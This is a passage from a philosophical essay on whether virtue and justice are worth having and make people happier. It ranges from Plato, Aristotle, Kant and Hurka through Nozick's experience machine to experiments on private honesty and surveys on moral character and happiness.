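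Hurka also separates virtue from right action. In *Right Act, Virtuous Motive*, he rejects both the view that virtuous motives are just those that lead to right acts and the view that right acts are just those that come from virtuous motives. He defines each by its relation to some more basic moral idea, so they often go together but don't have to. A man who returns deposits only because he fears losing business does the right thing without virtue, while a kind nurse who gives the wrong dose has the virtue but does the wrong thing.

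Hurka's claim that virtue is always worth less than its object is open to question. A starving prisoner who gives half of his last crust to another man may relieve that man's hunger for only ten minutes, but many people would think the gift finer than the small relief it brought. Hurka could reply that we admire the prisoner because giving up what he badly needed is evidence of an unusual character, and that we are confusing this with the value of a single act of love. That may be so, but it isn't how the case strikes most people. Against Hurka, *Virtue is a Great Moral Good* defends the Aristotelian view that virtue contributes to the virtuous person's welfare but is more than a part of it. On this view, the value of virtue is also different from, and in some sense greater than, the value that consequentialists give to states of affairs.

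Hurka's rule fits well with Ross's idea about desert. If it is good that people get what they deserve, then by Hurka's rule it is also good to want them to get it and to be distressed when they don't. A just person could then be someone who loves justice in the world. This describes the case of Peducaeus and the widow better than the harmony account does, provided we count her having what was hers as one of the goods he cared about.

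### What they could tell Glaucon

Glaucon wanted to hear both that justice is worth having for itself and that the just man is better off than the unjust man, even when the just man is on the rack and the unjust man is thriving. The table gives each philosopher's likely answer.

| | Is virtue worth having if nothing follows from it? | Is the tortured just man better off than the successful unjust man? |
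|---|---|---|
| **Aristotle** | Yes | Unclear: neither is happy |
| **Epicurus** | No | Yes, if he is wise |
| **The Stoics** | Yes | Yes, if he is fully virtuous |
| **Mill** | Yes, for people who have come to love it | Probably not |
| **Moore** | Usually not | He rejects the idea of "better off" as distinct from "better" |
| **Ross** | Yes | Not necessarily |
| **Hurka** | Yes, but less than the good it responds to | Not necessarily |

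Epicurus's second answer, as Diogenes Laertius reports it, is that a wise man would be happy even on the rack, and *Principal Doctrines* adds the consolation that extreme pain is short. This is hard to reconcile with what he says about injustice, because if a wise man can endure torture, a sufficiently tough criminal can presumably endure the risk of prison. Cicero complained that Epicureans call pain unbearable when threatening wrongdoers with it, but bearable when promising that the wise will be happy.

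Only the Stoics can give Glaucon both things he asked for, but they have to hold that torture does not make a man's life worse. Few people can believe that for long, and it removes the obvious reason not to torture him.

Ross and Hurka don't have to deny it. They can also give the just man a reason that concerns other people, and so avoid the charge, from Prichard's dilemma, that they are bribing him. But they can't promise that he will be better off for acting on that reason. When Peducaeus handed over the estate, he did something good but ended up much poorer than he could have been. Hurka can say that Peducaeus's concern for the widow was good in itself. Whether it was also good *for Peducaeus*, and by enough to make up for the money, depends on what makes a person's life go well.

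## Whether happiness is good in itself

Peducaeus gave away a fortune, and whether that left him better off depends on what happiness is. Most people never doubt that happiness is worth wanting for its own sake. It would be strange to ask what happiness is for, though people may ask that about justice.

In Plato's *Symposium* (1925 translation), Socrates recalls a conversation about love with a wise woman named Diotima. She asks him what a person who loves beautiful things will have once he gets them, and he can't answer. When she asks the same question about good things, Socrates finds it easier and answers that the person will be happy. Diotima says they don't need to ask why anyone wants to be happy, since "the answer seems to be ultimate" (204e–205a).

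She is talking about what people want, and an explanation of that could end with happiness even if some people's happiness isn't a good thing. She also says that people become happy by getting good things, so someone who wants to be happy still has to find out which things are good.

### Aristotle's two tests

One of Aristotle's two tests for the highest good in *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I* is finality. We choose flutes and money for the sake of something else, and honour, pleasure and the virtues both for themselves and for the sake of happiness. We never choose happiness for the sake of anything else, so it is the most final end.

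The other test is self-sufficiency, which means that the highest good must by itself make life desirable and lacking in nothing. Aristotle has in mind a life shared with parents, children, friends and fellow citizens, not a solitary one. He adds that we shouldn't count happiness as one good among others. If happiness were worth 100 and a pleasant afternoon 1, a person with both would have 101, so happiness alone would have lacked something. Aristotle probably means that a happy life lacks no important kind of good. If he meant that it lacks no good at all, nobody would ever have been happy, because any life could have contained one more pleasant afternoon.

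The finality test is odd too, because it isn't obvious why being useless should make something better, as Korsgaard (1986) points out in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*. In the *Republic*, Socrates says that the finest goods are those people want both for themselves and for their results. One explanation is that Aristotle thinks of happiness as an *inclusive end*, made up of a person's other ends in the best combination they can achieve. Happiness would then have no further use because it already includes everything worth having. But in Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle uses the same test to rank contemplation, the activity of understanding the world, above politics, and contemplation doesn't include a person's other ends.

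Korsgaard's own explanation is that some ends are worth pursuing only because of the conditions in which human beings live. People read detective stories for pleasure, but they need such amusements because they get tired. Doctors may love their work, but if theirs were the only good life, there would be no point in making everyone healthy. Aristotle wants an end that would make it worth being born. To find it, he asks what the gods do, since they have no needs or defects to overcome. He says it would be absurd to imagine them making contracts and returning deposits. On this view, a just man can value returning a bag of gold for its own sake, but doing so couldn't be what makes life worth living.

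Korsgaard seems to combine the question of whether something would be worth doing in a life without defects with the question of whether it would make such a life worth choosing. Enjoying a pleasant smell might be worth doing in such a life, but it surely wouldn't make the life worth choosing. Friendship seems to meet both conditions, which makes it hard to see why Aristotle should give contemplation a special place.

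### A villain's good fortune

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) denied that happiness, by which he meant general well-being and contentment with one's condition, is always good. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, he says that only a good will, roughly the determination to do what is right because it is right, is good without qualification. He doubts the value of happiness in a person without a good will because it tends to make such a person proud and presumptuous, and because an impartial spectator could never enjoy watching them prosper.

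The reason about pride shows only that happiness can have bad effects. The reason about the spectator applies even when happiness does no harm. If a murderer retired to an island where his pride couldn't hurt anybody and spent thirty contented years there, many people would still feel that something was wrong.

Kant makes a similar point about self-control and calm deliberation, which he thinks ancient philosophers praised too highly. A villain who stays cool is more dangerous, and Kant thinks the coolness itself makes him more abominable. This is a problem for anyone who praises harmony of the soul only for its calm, but not for Plato, who also requires wisdom.

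None of this conflicts with Diotima's claim because, as Korsgaard's distinction allows, people can want happiness for its own sake even if it is good only under a condition. Langton describes three ways in which the value of happiness could depend on a good will:

- *Happiness helps people to do their duty.* Kant does say that misery can tempt people to do wrong, but Langton doubts that this is his reason for giving happiness only conditional value.
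- *People with a good will deserve happiness.* Langton thinks this is Kant's main reason.
- *People with a good will choose happiness, and their choice makes it good.* This is Korsgaard's interpretation.

The desert and choice accounts differ on why happiness that comes by luck is good. Suppose a kind woman happens to meet an old friend on a train and is happy for a week. On the desert account, her happiness is good because she is a good person. If choice is what matters, Korsgaard has to say that the woman's general choice to pursue happiness covers a meeting she never planned.

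Babies are a problem for Kant's view that happiness is good only in someone with a good will. A baby laughing in the bath has no good will yet and has done nothing to deserve happiness, but an impartial spectator would surely be delighted. Kant's condition is more plausible if it excludes only people with a *bad* will.

Whether happiness of this kind is intrinsically good depends partly on what "intrinsically good" means. It isn't intrinsically good in the strict sense, because its value depends on something besides the happiness itself. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, also describes a looser sense, in which a state's intrinsic goodness is its share of the goodness in the world, whatever that share depends on. A virtuous person's pleasure can be intrinsically good in this looser sense even if pleasure is good only when a virtuous person has it.

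Kant's claim does little to answer Glaucon. Something can be good for a person without being good, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says of the villain's health. The murderer's thirty happy years may be good *for him*, and the spectator is upset because the murderer really is happy.

### Goods that need a good owner

Plato sometimes makes the bolder claim that the things people call good don't even benefit a bad person. In the *Euthydemus* (1924 translation), Socrates and a young man agree that everyone wants to prosper, and they list the things people usually think will help, such as wealth, health and good looks (278e–282d). Socrates argues that these things, like a carpenter's wood and tools, benefit a person only if he uses them, and that he needs knowledge to use them properly. He thinks a person without sense is better off poor, weak and timid, because he will then do less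 and make fewer mistakes. He concludes that wealth, health and the rest are worth nothing in themselves, but are greater goods than their opposites when wisdom guides them and greater evils when ignorance does.

In Plato's *Laws* (1926 translation), a visitor from Athens similarly says that health, beauty, wealth and absolute power are good for just people and bad for unjust ones (661a–d). He adds that even being alive is bad for an unjust man who has all these things, and would be worst if he lived forever.

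This would change the earlier sum, in which being just added 3 to a person's life and seeming just added 10. The table compares simple addition with two ways the value of a good reputation might depend on being just.

| | Reputation benefits everyone | Reputation benefits only the just | Reputation benefits the just and harms the unjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Just, seems just** | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| **Just, seems unjust** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
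| **Unjust, seems just** | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| **Unjust, seems unjust** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Glaucon's comparison, the just man loses 3 to 10 if the values are simply added. He wins 3 to 0 if reputation benefits only the just, and 3 to −10 if it also harms the unjust.

But the just man is also on the rack. The Athenian says that what people call evils really are evil for the just, so if justice is worth 3 and torture takes away 20, the just man ends up at −17. The unjust man is still better off at −10. So even if success harms unjust people, Plato has to show that it harms them more than torture harms the just, or that justice is worth much more than 3.

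The claim that success harms unjust people is also doubtful. The carpenter argument applies to things people use, but freedom from toothache isn't a tool, and a scoundrel seems better off without toothache. Wealth is more like a tool, but a shrewd cheat can use it well in the sense of getting what he wants from it. Socrates' example is a fool who blunders, whereas Glaucon compares the successful unjust man to a first-rate pilot or doctor.

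In the *Laws*, a Cretan named Clinias resists in much the same way. He agrees that a rich, strong and unjust man lives basely, but not that he lives badly, and certainly not that he lives unpleasantly or unprofitably. The translator, R. G. Bury, explains that the Greek for "to live badly" can mean to live wickedly or wretchedly, and that Clinias takes it in the second sense. The Athenian answers that his own view is more obvious than the fact that Crete is an island, and that as a lawgiver he would punish anyone who said that wicked people live pleasantly.

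His next and better argument concerns a father who believes that the most pleasant life is the happiest but not the most just. If the father wants his son to be as happy as possible, it is odd that he keeps telling him to be just. The father does have to explain himself, but he could admit that he also wants his son to treat other people well.

### Happiness as a feeling

Clinias thinks a happy life is a pleasant and profitable one, while the Athenian seems to mean something more. People use "happiness" for at least three things: a pleasant feeling, satisfaction with one's life or with getting what one wants, and a life that goes well.

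In 1974, the American philosopher Robert Nozick challenged the idea that only feelings matter with a thought experiment about a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick asked whether you should plug in for life. He expected most people to refuse, although someone who cared only about pleasant experiences should accept.

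The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that people's refusal to plug into the machine doesn't prove that contact with reality is good for them, since most people could value the wrong things. The better argument is that many people care about contact with reality, and the best explanation is that it is good for them.

The machine could also give an embezzler the experience of handing a fortune to a grateful widow, and all the calm that Socrates promises just people, but the widow would still be poor. If happiness is only a feeling, the embezzler would be as happy as honesty could have made him.

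Someone could accept all this and still call the embezzler happy, as long as they denied that his life was going well. Nozick's example therefore counts against the view that only feelings are good for a person, but happiness could still be a feeling.

### Are people just attached to the life they know?

Some people may refuse to plug in because they don't want to give up a familiar life, a tendency psychologists call *status quo bias*. Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. He gave each version of the story to 24 students. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) reports that 87% preferred the machine to life in a maximum-security prison, and 50% preferred it to life as a millionaire in Monaco. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) still argues that status quo bias and dislike of risk may explain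 why people refuse to plug in. But in his story the machine is the familiar life, so the same bias could explain why people stay.

Dan Weijers designed a more balanced test in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), which surveyed first-year philosophy and marketing students. Some read about a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences had been in the machine, and he now had to choose permanently between the two. About 55% of these students said he should choose the machine, whereas 16% of those who read Nozick's original story said they would plug in.

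Status quo bias explains only part of this difference of about 40 percentage points. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes 12 points to removing the status quo and another 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself. The other 16 came from reducing irrelevant factors in Nozick's story, such as some people's worry that the machine will break down even when told it won't.

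Rowland also noticed that Boris's life in the machine was much more enjoyable, so the students who chose it might have valued reality but valued pleasure more. Rowland gave 81 people a version in which both lives would be equally happy, and 73 of them chose reality. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters should say that the choice makes no difference, but just one of the 73 said this when explaining their answer.

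This is good evidence that most people don't think pleasure is all that matters. It doesn't show that they value reality very much, because even a slight preference for reality would decide between two equally pleasant lives.

Weijers's later survey suggests that they value reality partly because their real friends are in it. When people chose for themselves, 42% thought it best to accept a place in a machine. Among those told that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own, 68% did. Both groups would have *felt* that they were with their friends once they had plugged in, so people seem to stay out of the machine partly to be with their real friends. It would be odd to dismiss this attachment as a bias, even though it is an attachment to something familiar.

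### Satisfaction, and a life that goes well

Satisfaction can mean being content with one's life as a whole. This contentment can depend on a mistake, as when a man is pleased with his marriage because he doesn't know that his wife despises him. Satisfaction can also mean actually getting what one wants, which requires more than a feeling. Someone who wants to write a novel doesn't get this by floating in the experience machine's tank. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that on this view the minority who want to plug in would be better off doing so. Gyges also counts as satisfied on this view, because he got the throne he wanted.

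Kant sometimes describes happiness as the satisfaction of all our inclinations together. He doubts that anyone can form a definite idea of this total. A man with gout may therefore choose to eat what he likes and suffer for it, preferring a definite pleasure now to the vague happiness he expects from good health.

The third sense of happiness, closest to the Greek *eudaimonia*, does not specify what makes a life go well. In *The Human Good*, Korsgaard quotes the British philosopher Derek Parfit's description of *objective list theories*, according to which some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, being a good parent and moral goodness. If moral goodness belongs on the list, a just person has at least one good thing that Gyges lacks.

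### Putting virtue into the definition

Anyone who says that just people are happier faces a dilemma:

1. Either happiness includes virtue by definition or it doesn't.
2. If it does, the claim is empty, because it only tells us how the speaker uses the word "happy".
3. If it doesn't, the claim might be false, so it needs evidence.

If a philosopher tells Gyges that he isn't happy because happy people are, by definition, just, Gyges can reply that he still has his throne and only can't be called "happy". He can also ask why he should want to be happy in this sense. Diotima thought there was no need to ask why anyone wants to be happy. That was plausible when being happy meant having whatever is good for you, but it is less plausible once the definition includes virtue.

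If virtue isn't part of the definition of happiness, we have to find out whether just people are happier. It may turn out that most of them are but some aren't, which wouldn't satisfy Glaucon.

The best reply is that virtue can be part of happiness without being part of what the word "happiness" means. "The quickest way to the station" means the way that takes the least time, and someone with a watch might discover that this way goes over the footbridge. It is then true and informative to say that people who cross the footbridge take the quickest way. Similarly, a philosopher could start with a description of happiness that Gyges accepts, and then argue that a life without virtue doesn't fit it.

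Aristotle tries to do this. He admits that it sounds like a platitude to call happiness the highest good, and he looks for a fuller account by asking what human beings do:

1. If a thing has a function, its good lies in performing that function well, as a lyre player's good lies in playing well.
2. Human beings have a function, as eyes and hands do.
3. It isn't merely living, which plants do too, or perceiving, which animals do, so it must be activity that involves reason.
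4. To perform a function well is to perform it with the appropriate virtue.
5. So the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue.

Each step could be false, so this isn't an empty definition. Step 2 is doubtful because eyes may have a function even if whole people don't. Step 1 faces the same objection as the function argument in the *Republic*, that doing something well needn't benefit the person who does it. The conclusion also doesn't yet mention justice. "Virtue" here means whatever makes someone good at living by reason, and a clever embezzler reasons very well about some things, so Aristotle needs his later account of the virtues to exclude him.

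His self-sufficiency test may offer a simpler argument. We can ask whether Gyges' life, with everything he has gained, lacks anything. It may lack a friend who knows what he has done. His courtiers may admire him, but they believe he is someone who would never have murdered the king. He enjoys their trust much as a person in Nozick's tank enjoys friendship, except that Gyges knows it isn't real. People who would refuse to plug into the tank already think it matters whether such things are real, so they have a reason to think his life lacks something, even if they have never considered whether virtue is part of happiness.

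This argument works only against people who have to deceive their friends. A thief might have an accomplice who knows everything about him and likes him anyway. The argument also doesn't help Glaucon's just man, because his neighbours have a false idea of him too and hate him for crimes he didn't commit.

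## What experiments show about unobserved honesty and the happiness of moral people

Glaucon says that anyone with a ring like Gyges' would use it as he did, and Socrates says that such people are less happy than just ones. Both claims are partly empirical, and economists and psychologists have studied how people behave when nobody can check on them and whether moral people are happier.

### Rolling a die in private

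In an experiment Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi published in 2013, participants rolled a die in private and were paid according to the number they reported. The researchers could not tell whether a particular person had lied. But each number should come up about a sixth of the time, so if a third of a large group reports the best-paid number, some of them are lying.

In *Preferences for Truth-telling* (2019), Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond combined 90 studies of this kind, some of which used coins or draws from an urn. The studies covered 44,390 people in 47 countries. About half were students, and the rest included bankers, children and nuns. Abeler and colleagues compared the studies on a scale where −1 is the worst-paid report, 0 is what honest people would earn on average, and 1 is the best-paid report. The average was 0.234, whereas it would have been 1 if everyone had lied as profitably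 as possible.

Suppose people earn $1 for reporting a die roll of one, $2 for a two and so on up to $6. They would average $3.50 if they were all honest and $6 if they always reported a six. A score of 0.234 corresponds to about $4.09, so people gave up roughly three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

This doesn't mean that three quarters of them were honest. In nearly all the experiments with six outcomes, people claimed the second-best one more often than expected by chance, so some apparently lied but not as much as they could have. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites another analysis from 2019, which covered several kinds of cheating tasks and put the cheating rate at about 50%. Both figures could be right, because someone who rolls a two and reports a five has cheated but has still claimed a dollar less than the maximum.

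Glaucon's prediction is therefore wrong about dice. Many people pass up money that they could take without anyone being able to prove it.

### Fifty dollars and a throne

People could gain at most $50 by lying in these studies, and in most far less. Within this range, the stakes made almost no difference. Each extra dollar changed the average score by −0.005 in comparisons between studies and by 0.003 in comparisons within them. Abeler and colleagues conclude that even larger sums are unlikely to make everyone lie as much as possible.

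That seems too confident if the sums are very large. If the score really rose by 0.003 with each dollar, it would reach 1 after an increase of about $255. Such a projection is unreliable so far outside the data, but for the same reason we can't infer from people's honesty about $50 that they would be honest about a throne. The referee who turns down small bribes but would take ten million would look perfectly honest in these experiments.

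But the wrong was also small, and people who would lie to a researcher about a die roll might be horrified at the thought of murdering a king. In nearly a dozen of the studies, the money came from another participant rather than the researcher, and people behaved much the same.

### Being honest and looking honest

The people rolling dice were also less hidden than Gyges, because the researcher might suspect that a person who reported the best number was lying, even though nobody could prove it. In new experiments with more than 1,600 people, Abeler and colleagues tested whether the possibility of being suspected matters.

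In one experiment, people drew from an urn and reported whether they had won. When the researchers raised the chance of winning from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points, probably because claiming to have won looks suspicious only when few people win. In another experiment, a computer made the draw, so the researchers could later find out what each person had drawn. People lied significantly less, even though the researchers had made sure that lying wouldn't count against them later. A more recent die-roll study, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, likewise notes that people tend to report more honestly when they see the roll on a screen than when they roll the die themselves.

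People care about looking honest, as Glaucon thought, but this isn't their only motive besides money. If it were, they would often all settle on the same report, and this never happened. The explanation that fits best is that people dislike lying in itself, and dislike it more if their report makes them look like liars.

This is some evidence against Glaucon, but the "cost of lying" could be several things. Abeler and colleagues mention moral and religious reasons, reluctance to defy the person asking, and the wish to think well of oneself. Someone who reports a two because he would hate to think of himself as a liar may be protecting his opinion of himself rather than valuing honesty for its own sake. The ring would not remove that motive, because he would still know that he had lied.

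Glaucon's more important claim was that people would privately think it stupid not to use the ring, and none of these experiments tested that. People's behavior is an uncertain guide to their values. In *Beyond attention* (2026), healthy adults rolled a die under a cup, alone in an isolated room. Methylphenidate, a drug for attention disorders, made them less dishonest, presumably without changing their minds about whether honesty is worthwhile.

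Another experiment from 2026 is relevant to Plato's argument that people with quiet appetites won't steal. As its title indicates, *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* found that people may cheat more when a charity benefits. Greed can't fully explain this, so curing greed through education wouldn't necessarily make people honest.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would only tell us what people value, and not whether they are right to value it.

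### Are moral people happier?

Sun, Wu and Goodwin (2025), in *Are moral people happier*, compared people's moral reputations with how happy they said they were. People who knew the participants rated their character, since few of us are impartial about our own. Psyche's *Are morally good people any happier or sadder than others*, an account by one of the researchers, lists the main traits as compassion, respectfulness, honesty, fairness, loyalty and dependability, which Americans had judged most relevant to morality.

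There were three studies:

- Friends, relatives and partners rated American undergraduates, in samples of 221 and 286.
- 711 Chinese employees rated their coworkers' characters and reported their own well-being.
- Americans named some of the most moral, least moral and morally average people they knew. 281 of the people they named reported their own well-being, and other acquaintances rated their characters.

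People with better ratings generally reported more happiness and more meaning in their lives. The result mostly held up when the researchers allowed for religiosity, other demographic differences and how much the raters liked the person. However, better-rated students were happier in only one of the two undergraduate samples.

This is good evidence against the cynical view that moral people are generally miserable. But it doesn't test Glaucon's question, because the researchers measured character by reputation, and Glaucon asked about a just man whom others think unjust. Raters would have judged that man one of the least moral people they knew, and Glaucon's successful unjust man one of the most moral. The results would look the same even if *being* just did nothing for people's happiness and *seeming* just did a lot.

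Allowing for how much the raters liked each person only partly rules out the effects of reputation. An employer may promote a woman because he trusts her, even if he doesn't like her much, and she would still owe the promotion to her reputation. Psyche suggests that moral people may be happier partly because they have better relationships and others like and respect them. These are close to the rewards that Adeimantus asked Socrates to leave out. Honest people may also be happier because they have less to hide, a suggestion that would help Socrates more but that the studies didn't test.

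In *What is the moral person like*, Pringle, Sun and Carlson tried to separate character from reputation. Using two samples totaling 458 people, they distinguished the view of a person's character that the person and their acquaintances share from what only one side believes. The shared view is probably the better guide to what someone is really like. According to PsyPost's *Moral character is shaped by self view reputation and shared perceptions*, people who were more moral by this shared view were more generous in a game about contributing to a common fund and more respected by others, but their overall well-being wasn't clearly higher. This isn't a perfect test either, since Glaucon's unjust man could fool his acquaintances and claim to be moral on the questionnaire.

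It is also unclear what causes what. Happiness might make people kinder, or people in distress might be too preoccupied to think about anyone else. Friends may also tend to think well of cheerful people.

Prinzing (2026), in *Aristotle was right*, describes research that avoids some of these problems by following the same people from one moment to the next. He and his colleagues asked 1,218 adolescents and adults about 43,164 moments in their lives. Situations that call for compassion, patience or self-control were unpleasant, as one might expect of situations that involve suffering, irritation or temptation. But people tended to feel better than usual when they showed more of these virtues than usual, although the results for pleasant feelings were more mixed among the adults.

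Comparing people with themselves rules out the explanation that some people are just born both cheerful and patient, but Prinzing acknowledges that people may be more patient on days when they already feel well. Patience and self-control are also closer to Plato's harmony than to ordinary justice. A man could be patient and self-controlled while embezzling money, so the research gives some support to the claim that harmony is pleasant, but little to the claim that honesty is.

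In laboratory experiments, however, people who cheated felt better afterwards than people who didn't, and undeserved money wasn't the reason. They seem to have been pleased with themselves. This suggests that injustice doesn't always bring immediate regret, but it doesn't refute Plato's portrait of the tyrant, because someone could feel good after a small undetected cheat and still be miserable after a lifetime of large ones.

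Caring about morality may also have mixed effects, depending on how people care. Taher, Goutallier and colleagues (2025), in *The (Un)Happy Moralist*, found that people who regarded being moral as an important part of who they were tended to feel more connected to others. Those who were always noticing moral questions tended to brood and were more often depressed, though they also reported more meaning and satisfaction in life.

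These results are all averages, while Socrates claimed that justice makes people better off without exception. The averages would interest a parent deciding how to bring up a child, but they wouldn't give the retired cheat a reason to regret his one fraud.

### Can a wicked person be happy?

These studies measure happiness by asking people how they feel and how satisfied they are. Someone who thinks virtue is part of happiness will object that the studies measure the wrong thing, so it matters whether people ordinarily use the word "happiness" to include virtue.

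Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues, in *True Happiness*, gave people short stories about characters who felt good, rarely felt bad and were very satisfied with their lives. In one story, a nurse called Sarah loves her job at a children's hospital. Some readers learned that she loves it because she helps sick children by giving them vitamins, and others that she loves it because she poisons them. Readers then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the character was happy. The table gives the average ratings from several of the experiments.

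| | Immoral character | Moral character |
|---|---|---|
| **"Is happy", each reader sees one version** | 5.44 | 6.34 |
| **"Is happy", each reader sees both versions** | 5.63 | 6.48 |
| **"Is happy", after a short lecture on happiness** | 3.88 | 6.27 |
| **"Is happy", compared with "feels good"** | 5.87 | 6.59 |
| **"Feels good"** | 6.57 | 6.60 |

People thought the immoral characters felt just as good as the moral ones, but were less willing to call them happy. Experts on happiness responded the same way.

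The lecture tested whether readers simply didn't want to say anything nice about a poisoner. Half the audience heard that happiness goes with selfishness and poor health. They came away thinking less of happiness, but they were just as reluctant to call a bad person happy. In another experiment, readers rated a violent white supremacist as *happier* than a shallow man who lied and used people, though dislike would predict the opposite. Phillips and colleagues conclude that morality is part of the ordinary concept of happiness.

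Kneer and Haybron (2023) disagree in *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*. They looked again at the readers who had seen both versions of a story and found that 67% had given the two characters exactly the same rating, so a minority had produced the difference in the averages. Many of that minority thought the bad characters were ill or deceiving themselves, especially in the cases of a man who raped his niece and a janitor who stole to buy alcohol. About 80% of readers rated the two versions of Sarah equally happy.

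In their own experiment, Kneer and Haybron used wrongdoers whose neighbours approved of their conduct. One was Simon, a plantation owner in the American South who has a close family, sleeps well and pays little attention to the slaves he keeps in harsh conditions. About four in five of the 164 participants rated the wrongdoer exactly as happy as a similar but decent man. When the researchers asked directly how people use the word "happy", about four in five said it describes only a person's state of mind.

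The stories also differ in what makes the character happy, which could matter. Sarah is happy *because* she poisons children, while Simon enjoys his family and hobbies and hardly thinks about his slaves. Some people might doubt that pleasure in cruelty is real happiness, but accept that a cruel man can be happy about other things. Still, Kneer and Haybron have the better evidence on the narrower question of whether most people think virtue is part of what "happiness" means. Even in the experiments in the table, the average reader agreed that the immoral character was happy, except in the experiment with the lecture, where the rating fell just below the middle of the scale.

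People seem to share Plato's suspicion that wickedness disturbs the soul. *No Peace for the Wicked* (Prinzing and Fredrickson, 2023) reports three experiments with 1,185 people, in which readers thought immorality upsets a person's inner harmony and so gets in the way of good feelings. A summary by the Cognitive Science Society traces the idea to the *Republic*, among other texts. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding that readers thought bad characters felt just as good, though the stories in that experiment had told them so outright. Believing that the wicked have no peace of mind also doesn't make it true, and most people have little chance to learn how undetected cheats feel.

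A philosopher who says that Gyges isn't happy therefore can't claim to be reporting what most people mean by the word. Plato could reply, as Penner does about justice, that what people mean doesn't settle what happiness is. But then he needs an argument that people like Gyges are missing something good for them, which surveys about the word "happy" can't provide.

In related experiments about socially accepted wrongdoing, most people thought a bad character made someone's life much less of a "good life", but not that it made him less happy or worse off. Clinias draws much the same distinction in the *Laws*.
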